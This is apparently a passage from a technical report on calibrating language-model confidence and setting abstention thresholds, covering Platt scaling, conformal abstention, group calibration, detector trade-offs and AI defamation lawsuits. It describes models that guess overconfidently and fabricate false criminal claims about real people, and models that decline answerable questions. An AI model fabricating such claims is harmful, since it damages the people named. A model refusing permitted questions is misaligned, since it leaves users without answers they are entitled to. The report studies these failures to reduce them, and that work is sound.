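| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, after changing 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B has a better Brier score than the uncorrected A, although A contains all the information a system needs and B contains none. The score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a lower Brier score does not by itself show that calibration has improved. The expected calibration error can miss miscalibration because errors in the same bin can cancel out. If answers scored 0.7 are right 90% of the time for familiar people and 50% of the time for obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, that bin's error is zero.

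### Fitting a slope and an offset

The standard correction is *logistic calibration*, also called Platt scaling. Let z be the raw score before its conversion to a probability. For P(True), the model's own verdict on its answer, z is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The calibrated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β)).

The slope α and the offset β are the only numbers to fit. A developer runs the model on a few hundred questions not used in training, marks each answer right or wrong, and finds the α and β that make those results most probable.

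With a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −1, a raw score of 0.95 (z = 3) becomes 0.62, and a raw score of 0.73 (z = 1) becomes 0.38. The slope pulls extreme values towards the middle, and the offset lowers every value. Since the slope is positive, the answers stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. Two answers with the same stated confidence of 0.9 also stay tied.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than logistic calibration. It fits a curve of any shape that never slopes downwards, so it can follow irregular errors but is also more likely to fit noise in a small sample. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared the two methods with temperature scaling, which fits a slope but no offset, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. Logistic calibration consistently did best in those tests.

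### Choosing which answers to show

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared a calibrated score with two more ambitious approaches. Qwen3-14B, an open model, answered short factual questions without search. With a threshold of τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and "I don't know" scored zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above τ. The main tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

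The baseline was a filter on P(True), with a slope and offset fitted on 500 questions from TriviaQA. It showed an answer only if the calibrated probability was above the threshold.

The second approach was a *learned selector*, a version of the model with a small trained add-on for judging answers. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, and the selector learned from these 8,000 examples to predict which answers were right. It saw only the question and the proposed answer. Terven and colleagues then calibrated it on the same 500 questions they used for the filter.

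The third approach used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn high rewards. The answering model itself learned when to say "I don't know". Terven and colleagues trained the selector and each of the four variants of this approach, A to D, three times with different random seeds.

They tested everything without refitting on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 questions from NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The table gives coverage, selective risk and average points per question over the two thresholds.

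| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Risk | Points | NQ-Open: coverage | Risk | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
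| Reinforcement learning A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| Reinforcement learning B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| Reinforcement learning C | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Reinforcement learning D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, filtering answers by uncalibrated P(True) was worse than always abstaining. Calibration alone made it slightly better than always abstaining, lowering the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 and leaving the AUROC unchanged at 0.779. The selector had a higher AUROC of 0.852 and a lower calibrated Brier score of 0.154.

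The selector covers more questions than the calibrated filter almost entirely at the stricter threshold, 0.85. At 0.65, both answered about 40% of the TriviaQA questions, and the selector's answers were wrong less often (16.2% against 23.0%). At 0.85, the filter showed two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong. The filter's calibrated scores almost never exceeded 0.85 because P(True) did not separate right from wrong answers well enough to justify a higher probability.

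This also affects the headline fall in selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. About a third of the selector's answers came from the stricter threshold, while nearly all of the filter's came from the looser one, so the drop to 16.2% at 0.65 is a fairer comparison.

Terven and colleagues also fitted P(True) to the selector's 8,000 training examples, but the extra labelled data barely changed its results. Unlike the selector, a fit with only a slope and an offset cannot learn, for instance, that the model is unreliable on a particular kind of question.

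### What happened on the second set of questions

On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so a system that always said "I don't know" would have done better by this measure. The calibrated probabilities were far too high there. If they were correct, at most 35% of the answers shown at a threshold of 0.65 would be wrong, but the actual error rates were 63.2% for the filter and 45.7% for the selector. At 0.85, where the limit is 15%, a third of the selector's answers were wrong.

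The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for P(True). Refitting the selector's slope and offset on NQ-Open questions might therefore have fixed much of the problem, but that requires labelled questions of the new kind.

Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed reference answer after minor clean-up. They reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the rejected answers were correct (21 from TriviaQA and 19 from NQ-Open), as were all 64 accepted answers. The reviewed responses were not a random sample, so these numbers do not give an overall error rate for the grading. The review was also not fully independent, since ChatGPT proposed the labels and a single annotator checked them.

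Correcting the reviewed labels hardly changed the selector's lead over the filter on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the corrections raised the selector's score from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so it is unclear whether the selector is better or worse than always abstaining there. Most of the responses still have only the automatic label.

### Why the reinforcement learning was inconclusive

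All four variants trained on the same 504 questions. Each question appeared three times, and the model wrote eight responses each time. Training compared each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Variant A split the eight responses into two groups of four, while B kept them in one group. Both gave each question a single threshold, while C used three thresholds (0.60, 0.75 and 0.90) for every question. D used the same prompts as C, but its rewards were always calculated with a threshold of 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt stated.

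On TriviaQA, B scored 0.008 points higher than A on average, C scored 0.010 higher than B, and C scored 0.036 higher than D. Chance could easily explain these differences, because all three 99% intervals include zero, and C beat D in two of the three training runs but lost in the other.

The models also responded weakly to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced C's coverage by only 2.0 percentage points and D's by 2.2. This may be partly because of how the training compares responses. With a threshold of 0.60, a right answer earns 0.40 and a wrong one −0.60. With 0.90, they earn 0.10 and −0.90. The gap is one point at both thresholds, so if all eight responses in a group are answers, the comparison is the same and the model learns nothing about the size of the penalty. It can learn this only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

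These results suggest trying a selector before reinforcement learning. The three selector runs took 1.9 hours of training in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. The results cover one model, one recipe and a small training budget, so they do not show that reinforcement learning fails to teach abstention.

### Conformal abstention

A fitted slope and offset come with no promise about future errors. *Conformal abstention* does offer one, and it works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose the threshold as follows. Take n calibration questions with known answers, and let W be the number of them on which the system would show a wrong answer. Raising the threshold can only reduce W. The system uses the lowest threshold for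 which

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 500 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may release at most 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just under 5% and (25 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just over. The chance of releasing a wrong answer to a new question is then guaranteed to be at most 5%, averaged over the possible calibration sets. Statisticians call this a finite-sample guarantee because it holds for a calibration set of any size.

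The extra 1 stands for the new question. If someone already knew the results for all 501 questions, they could choose the lowest threshold that releases at most 25 wrong answers. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 501, the chance that its answer is one of those wrong answers is at most 25/501. In practice nobody knows whether the new answer is right, so the rule counts it as wrong, which can only make the threshold stricter.

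The rule also requires a minimum number of calibration questions. With n questions, even a threshold that released no wrong answers would fail if 1/(n + 1) were above the limit, so a 5% limit requires at least 19. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 10 or 15 questions with this limit, the system abstained every time.

However, the guarantee counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose the system in the example releases only 60 answers on the 500 calibration questions, and 24 of them are wrong. Those 24 errors are 4.8% of all the questions, which meets the 5% limit, but they are 40% of the answers users see.

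The same gap appears in the experiments. One experiment used Gemini Pro, 800 calibration questions from TriviaQA and a limit of 10%. When the score was based on agreement between repeated answers, the system gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the test questions, which is below the limit. But it abstained on 65.3%, so about 20% of the answers it showed were wrong. When the score was based on the probability of the answer's words instead, it abstained on 54.4%, and about 14% of the answers it showed were wrong.

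A third score counted how many of ten extra answers matched the main one. With this score, the system abstained on every question. Presumably the model repeated the same wrong answer all ten times on more than 10% of the questions, so even requiring all ten to match would have exceeded the limit.

### Guarantees for the answers shown

Limiting selective risk is harder because a higher threshold does not always reduce it. In the ten made-up questions at the start, a threshold of 0.78 leaves five answers, one of them wrong, so the selective risk is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.82 removes a correct answer and increases the risk to 25%. The argument behind conformal abstention requires that errors never increase as the threshold rises.

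Statistical tests can avoid this problem. *COIN* (2025) computes a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among the shown answers and chooses a threshold that keeps this estimate within the limit. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) tests several candidate thresholds and accepts one only if it produces so few errors that this result would be very unlikely if the true error rate were equal to the limit.

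This takes more data than it may seem. With ten candidate thresholds and a 10% overall chance of a false guarantee, each threshold must pass its test at the 1% level. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in N shown answers would be 0.9 to the power N, which first drops below 1% at N = 44. So a 10% limit on selective risk needs at least 44 shown answers in the calibration set, all of them correct. For limits of 20% and 30%, the minimums are 21 and 13. With the 60 released answers in the earlier example, a single error would fail the test at the 10% limit, whereas conformal abstention with a 5% limit allowed 24 errors.

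*LEC* (2025) relaxes the requirement by controlling the error rate on average instead of with high probability, which lets the system show more answers.

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' rule instead. If 40% of all answers are right, and the system shows 30% of its answers, including 60% of the right ones, then 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 80% of the shown answers are right. Their guarantee is slightly lower than this figure. To derive it, they treat the share of right answers in the calibration set as the exact probability of answering a new question correctly. With 500 questions, that share could easily be off by four percentage points, so the guarantee looks weaker than they claim. On average across six question sets, 75% of the answers their best method showed were right.

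### Questions that differ from the calibration set

All of these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. More precisely, the questions must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the new question and the calibration questions is equally likely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if the new questions come from a different distribution.

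Questions about unfamiliar entities are likely to break this assumption. Calibration questions need known answers, so they tend to be about well-documented people and things, whereas users can ask about a village doctor or a person who does not exist.

A change in the mix of familiar and obscure entities is enough to make calibrated probabilities wrong. Suppose answers with a certain raw score are right 80% of the time for familiar entities and 30% of the time for obscure ones. If nine-tenths of the calibration set concerns familiar entities, calibration will convert this score to 0.75. But if half of the users' questions concern obscure entities, only 55% of answers with this score will be right. The correct probability for invented entities is zero, whatever the score.

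This example assumes that the model gives similar scores to both groups, which seems realistic. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the products that models recommended existed in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations existed when the test used popular items, compared with 28.2% when it used unpopular ones. Claude's share dropped from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average confidence hardly changed. Choosing the threshold more carefully cannot make up for a score that carries almost no information. Conformal abstention based on that confidence reduced the share of made-up products by a median of only 0.02 percentage points across 48 settings, and the share rose in 18 of them.

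A score can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. In a test on rare diseases, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest, while the AUROC of its answer probability fell from 0.79 to 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, so a slope fitted on the less rare diseases would have the wrong sign for the rarest.

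The same model's stated confidence did much better on the rarest diseases, with an AUROC of 0.905, so the failure depends on which score is used. But even a score that ranks answers well helps little when almost every answer is wrong. The models named at most 5% of these diseases correctly, and in the 10% of cases where they were most confident, they were right only 2% to 18% of the time.

### Calibrating groups separately

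An obvious remedy is to calibrate familiar and obscure entities separately. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, show why this might be needed. They asked Mistral 7B for the birth years of thousands of people and scored the answers with SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement between repeated answers. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy, but the match was worse for people with few links to their Wikipedia pages. Confidence was also far from accuracy for most Indian and Chinese people, though the match was satisfactory for Americans and the French.

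Chen and colleagues trained a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups based on the model's hidden states, instead of choosing groups by hand. They then fitted a separate isotonic regression for each group. The table gives some of the resulting Brier scores at half their published values, because the published scores apparently add the squared error for "right" to the one for "wrong".

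| Questions and score | Uncalibrated | One calibration for all | Separate calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years, Mistral 7B, agreement | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Birth years, LLaMA 13B, agreement | 0.322 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| Company founders, LLaMA 7B, agreement | 0.250 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
| Composers, Mistral 7B, agreement | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| Composers, Mistral 7B, stated confidence | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 |

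Most of the improvement comes from ordinary calibration. Calibrating each group separately adds a lot in some cases and almost nothing in others, such as Mistral's answers about birth years. However, an average over everyone can hide a large improvement for a small group. The calibration curves for different levels of popularity and different nationalities moved closer to the ideal. The method had no clear advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue.

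Popularity can also be an extra input to a single calibration. Ni and colleagues added measures of how well known the entities are, which lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. Ordinary calibration would have produced some of that drop, because it also lowers scores that are too high. Ordinary calibration also substantially reduced the expected calibration error, and the versions with popularity reached about 0.05. Ni and colleagues suggest that ordinary calibration mainly corrects the scale of the scores, so popularity probably helps mainly by better separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were smaller when the model had to estimate popularity itself.

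Conformal abstention needs separate groups for the same reason. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that one threshold can keep the average error within the limit while the error on hard questions far exceeds it. Suppose 50 of the 500 calibration questions concern obscure entities and account for 20 of the 24 wrong answers. The system then gives wrong answers to 40% of the questions about obscure entities, compared with under 1% of the others. A separate 5% limit for the obscure group would allow only one wrong answer on its 50 questions, so the system might have to abstain on nearly all of them.

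A score is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within every group of questions on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, since a question may concern both an obscure person and an academic citation. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a score that is calibrated overall but too high for academic citations and too low for US state capitals. Each added group needs enough labelled questions, and these are hardest to find for obscure entities.

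The system also has to put each new question in the right group. If a village doctor shares a footballer's name, the system may treat the doctor as a familiar entity and apply the calibration meant for famous people, which gives a higher probability for the same score. Invented entities are easy to calibrate in principle, because every answer about them is wrong, but a system that could reliably recognise them could abstain without computing a probability.

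## Setting the threshold: false alarms against missed fabrications

A system that estimates the probability that its answer is right still needs a rule for when to show the answer. The rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and someone has to put a number on that.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, showing it earns on average

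p − (1 − p)L.

This beats the zero points for abstaining when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the system should answer only when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With a penalty of 3, three right answers make up for one wrong one, so answering breaks even when three answers in four are right. (A 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

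For the ten made-up questions at the start, the threshold was 0.7, which corresponds to a penalty of about 2.33 for each wrong answer. The system showed four right answers and two wrong ones, so it scored 4 − 2 × 2.33, or about −0.7. Abstaining every time would have scored better. The rule failed because the confidence scores were too high.

The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. The system should abstain when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, it should answer only when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8,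 the same as for L = 4. It also points out that a system only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Calibration therefore matters most close to the threshold.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy, the usual headline score, gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Since wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

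Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first asking the questions alone and then adding an instruction never to abstain. The table shows percentages of all questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
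| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred, roughly 6 correctly and 56 incorrectly. If its other answers stayed much the same, it had been declining questions that it had about a 9% chance of guessing correctly. Declining these is sensible if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.1. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often.

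*Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it is unsure of. Developers still often report accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on its scale, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

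They argue that models learn to guess because developers choose data and training methods that raise these scores. This seems likely, but they did not test whether optimizing for different scores would produce a more cautious model.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when the rule rewards guessing and abstain when it penalizes errors heavily.

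They tested this on the same SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple check for fabrications. The model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, the system shows the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

Without a stated penalty, the check removed many wrong answers and some right ones. The table gives the numbers per hundred questions, derived from the published scores. The last column divides the right answers lost by the wrong answers removed. The check is worth using when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher than this ratio.

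| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Check pays above L = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 | 0.3 |

The check is worth using even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, because accuracy fell for all four models.

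The researchers then added the rule to each question, for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They worded it as an equivalent reward for abstaining, so for a penalty of 3 the prompt offered 75% credit for "I don't know". With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating a penalty of 1 raised every model's score at that penalty, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question.

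With the penalty stated, the check improved every model's score at every setting. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. At L = 0, abstaining is pointless, so the check had the model pick the better of its two answers. That raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, but developers no longer had to give up accuracy to adopt the method.

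At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still not enough. A check based on agreement can't fix this completely, because it misses errors that the model repeats.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

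Other tests give less reason to rely on the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, which implies thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and telling them to decide based on their confidence made no real difference.

The researchers then applied the rule outside the model, withholding an answer whenever the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. But the models' stated confidence was far too high, so they all still scored below zero, which is what always abstaining would have scored.

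In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the wording of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made these models abstain less, by 5.5 percentage points. One version made inconsistent decisions on about 40% of the questions across five thresholds, such as refusing at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

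Changing the format had a much larger effect. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. The rate had little room to rise, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also showed increases of at most 3.4 points. So a model that abstains often under a stated penalty may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the size of the penalty.

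The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested are much larger than Moon's, which may explain why they did respond. Their prompt also gave the threshold directly, whereas Wang and colleagues gave the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) stated the points for right, wrong and refused answers to multiple-choice questions. Moon reports that the models in that study refused more as the penalty grew but fell short of the best policy, and that they chose better when they took separate steps to answer, estimate their confidence and make the decision. Zong and colleagues also found that stating the payoffs gave only loose control. A developer who needs a particular threshold should therefore apply it in software to a calibrated score.

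### How common fabrications are

The same detector can be worth using for one set of questions and harmful for another. Take a detector that catches 80% of fabrications and raises false alarms on 10% of right answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and every answer is either right or a fabrication.

| | 300 would-be fabrications | 50 would-be fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications caught | 240 | 40 |
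| Fabrications missed | 60 | 10 |
| Right answers withheld | 70 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 30% |
| Wrong answers among those shown | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Detector beats showing everything when L exceeds | 0.29 | 2.4 |

With 300 fabrications, the detector withholds 310 answers, of which 240 are wrong. Withholding them saves 240L points and loses 70, so the detector raises the score when the penalty L is above 70/240, or about 0.29. With 50 fabrications, it saves 40L points and loses 95, so the break-even penalty rises to 95/40, or about 2.4. Most of the answers it withholds are then right, because right answers far outnumber fabrications.

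These break-even values follow from the threshold rule. When there are 300 fabrications, a flagged answer has a 23% chance of being right, which is the threshold for L = 0.29. When there are only 50, a flagged answer has a 70% chance of being right, so withholding it makes sense only if errors are quite harmful.

There is also an upper limit on L. With 300 fabrications, an answer that passes the detector is right about 91% of the time. If L is above 10.5, that isn't accurate enough, and the system should abstain on every question. With 50 fabrications, the limit rises to 85.5.

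A developer can't use a benchmark to determine the number of would-be fabrications, because that number depends on who the users are and what they ask. Questions about village doctors may produce many more than questions about celebrities.

### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

The 80% and 10% describe one cut-off on the detector's score. Flagging more answers catches more fabrications and raises more false alarms. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots this trade-off for every possible cut-off. The horizontal axis is the share of right answers flagged, and the vertical axis is the share of fabrications caught. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve.

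The table shows three points on the curve of a made-up detector. Joining them with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.89. The last three columns give the total score for 1,000 questions, which is the number of right answers shown minus L times the number of fabrications shown.

| Cut-off | Right answers flagged | Fabrications caught | 300 fabrications, L = 3 | 300 fabrications, L = 9 | 50 fabrications, L = 3 |
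|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0% | 0% | −200 | −2,000 | 800 |
| Few flags | 5% | 60% | 305 | −415 | **843** |
| Medium | 10% | 80% | **450** | 90 | 825 |
| Many flags | 25% | 90% | 435 | **255** | 698 |

Each column has a different best cut-off, though the detector and its AUROC are the same in all three. Flagging more answers is worthwhile as long as the extra fabrications caught, multiplied by L, outnumber the extra right answers lost. If π is the share of answers that would be fabrications, the best point is where the slope of the curve has fallen to

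(1 − π) / (πL).

When L = 3, this slope is 0.78 with 300 fabrications and 6.3 with 50. The curve is as steep as 6.3 only near the bottom left corner, where the system flags few answers.

AUROC can't be used to set the threshold because it doesn't depend on π or L. It can't always be used to choose between detectors either. Suppose one detector catches 78% of fabrications with no false alarms, and another catches all of them but flags 22% of right answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.89. With 50 fabrications and L = 3, the first detector scores 917 and the second 741. With 300 fabrications and L = 9, the first scores 106 and the second 546.

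*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that choosing a point on the ROC curve is equivalent in theory to Chow's rule, and that in practice the costs are usually unknown. One method it describes caps how often the system may abstain and minimizes cost within that limit. The developer doesn't have to name a penalty, but the resulting cut-off still implies one. A developer who picks the medium cut-off when there are 300 fabrications is acting as if L were between 0.6 and 3.5.

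### One threshold for every question

If the system's scores were the true probabilities that its answers are correct, one threshold would suit all questions with the same penalty for errors. In practice, the same score corresponds to different probabilities for familiar and unfamiliar names, so a single threshold is too strict for one group and too lenient for the other.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 questions are about familiar names and would produce 45 fabrications, while the other 100 are about unfamiliar names and would produce 60. Assume that L = 3 and that the hypothetical detector works equally well on both groups, which is generous. The medium cut-off is then the best single choice, with a total score of about 743. With this cut-off, about 1% of the answers shown for familiar names are wrong, compared with 25% for unfamiliar names. The system scores zero on the unfamiliar names, so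 users would be no worse off if it never answered questions about them.

Using the "few flags" cut-off for familiar names and the "many flags" cut-off for unfamiliar ones raises the total to about 770.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports the same principle for classifying remote-sensing images. When the probability estimates contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for each class do better.

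Moon also tested a case closer to unfamiliar names, calibrating P(True) on TriviaQA and applying it to PopQA questions drawn evenly from ten levels of popularity. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had always abstained. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system abstain too often instead. A developer who has to use one calibration set for everything would probably do less harm with one that contains many obscure names, though the system would withhold more answers about familiar ones.

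### Who sets the penalty

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, as Kalai and colleagues describe them, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking makes L greater than zero but doesn't determine its size. In a talk on the same work, Kalai's coauthor Santosh Vempala says that the penalty can be as large as one likes and that the right confidence level could change with the context. For example, a made-up expansion of "PGGB" does little damage, while an invented criminal record can put someone out of work.

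A model's behavior implies a penalty for wrong answers even if nobody chose one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, given no threshold, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. This corresponds to L = 0.63, so the model acts as if the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the reward for a right one. That penalty may be fine for trivia, but it's much too low for claims about whether someone has been to prison.

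The developer sets the threshold. The user loses when the system withholds a good answer, but most of the harm from a false claim falls on the person named, who usually takes no part in the conversation and may never see it. A developer who tuned L only for user satisfaction would therefore set it too low for questions about private people.

Several people have complained or sued over such claims. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, objected that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. Accounts differ on whether he sued. Milo and Wheeler (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI defames?*, write that he sued OpenAI and that the parties resolved the case in early 2024 after ChatGPT's output was corrected. A later round-up of five disputes, 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), reports that he sent a legal notice but never sued.

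Mark Walters, a US radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and it falsely answered that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. According to 蕃新聞, the court did so partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters had shown neither negligence nor damage. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* adds that the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and to expert testimony that the company leads the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

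Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. He said Meta kept publishing false claims for nine months after he first complained. He and Meta settled that August. He then sued Google over invented accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to get the case dismissed in July 2026. The court has not yet decided whether Google is liable.

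Hood, Walters and Starbuck are public figures with some means of answering back, but a private person may find it harder. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) quotes a complaint by a Utah man who alleges that Google's AI Overview invented sex-crime allegations against him. He says strangers confronted him in shops, clients left, and people refused to believe his denials because the information came from Google. No court has tested these claims.

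Companies also make such complaints. Wolf River Electric, a solar firm in Minnesota, says an AI summary in Google's search results falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The firm claims losses of $24.7 million.

A higher threshold would not have prevented every case of this kind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) mentions *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which the output allegedly merged documents about two people with similar names. Each document may have been accurate, so a system could easily give the merged answer a high probability.

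The same post counts nine such suits in US courts by June 2026. That number is a poor measure of how often models defame people, since many of those affected will never find out and few can afford to sue. The law also doesn't yet put much pressure on developers to raise L. If other courts follow the Georgia ruling, a prominent warning may protect a company about as well as a stricter threshold, without requiring the model to withhold answers.

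### What caution costs

Caution has a price too, and a developer can easily pay more than the penalty justifies. Moon's results show this well. With a threshold of 0.5, the "I abstain" line left the small models answering only about 7% of questions, with 82% of those answers right. A threshold on calibrated P(True) let them answer 46%, with 71% right. The more cautious system made fewer errors but scored about 5 points per hundred questions, compared with 18 for the other. (Moon calibrated the scores on the same question sets, which favours the threshold.)

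*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found a smaller drawback in a test of 50 questions. Simple instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering any question they should have declined, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. With so few questions, one or two more or fewer refusals would noticeably change that figure.

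A user who gets no answer may turn to a worse source, or stop using a system that declines so often. If the threshold is stricter for unfamiliar names, these losses fall mainly on people asking about a local politician, a minor artist or a doctor they are about to visit. Answers to such questions are often the hardest to find elsewhere.

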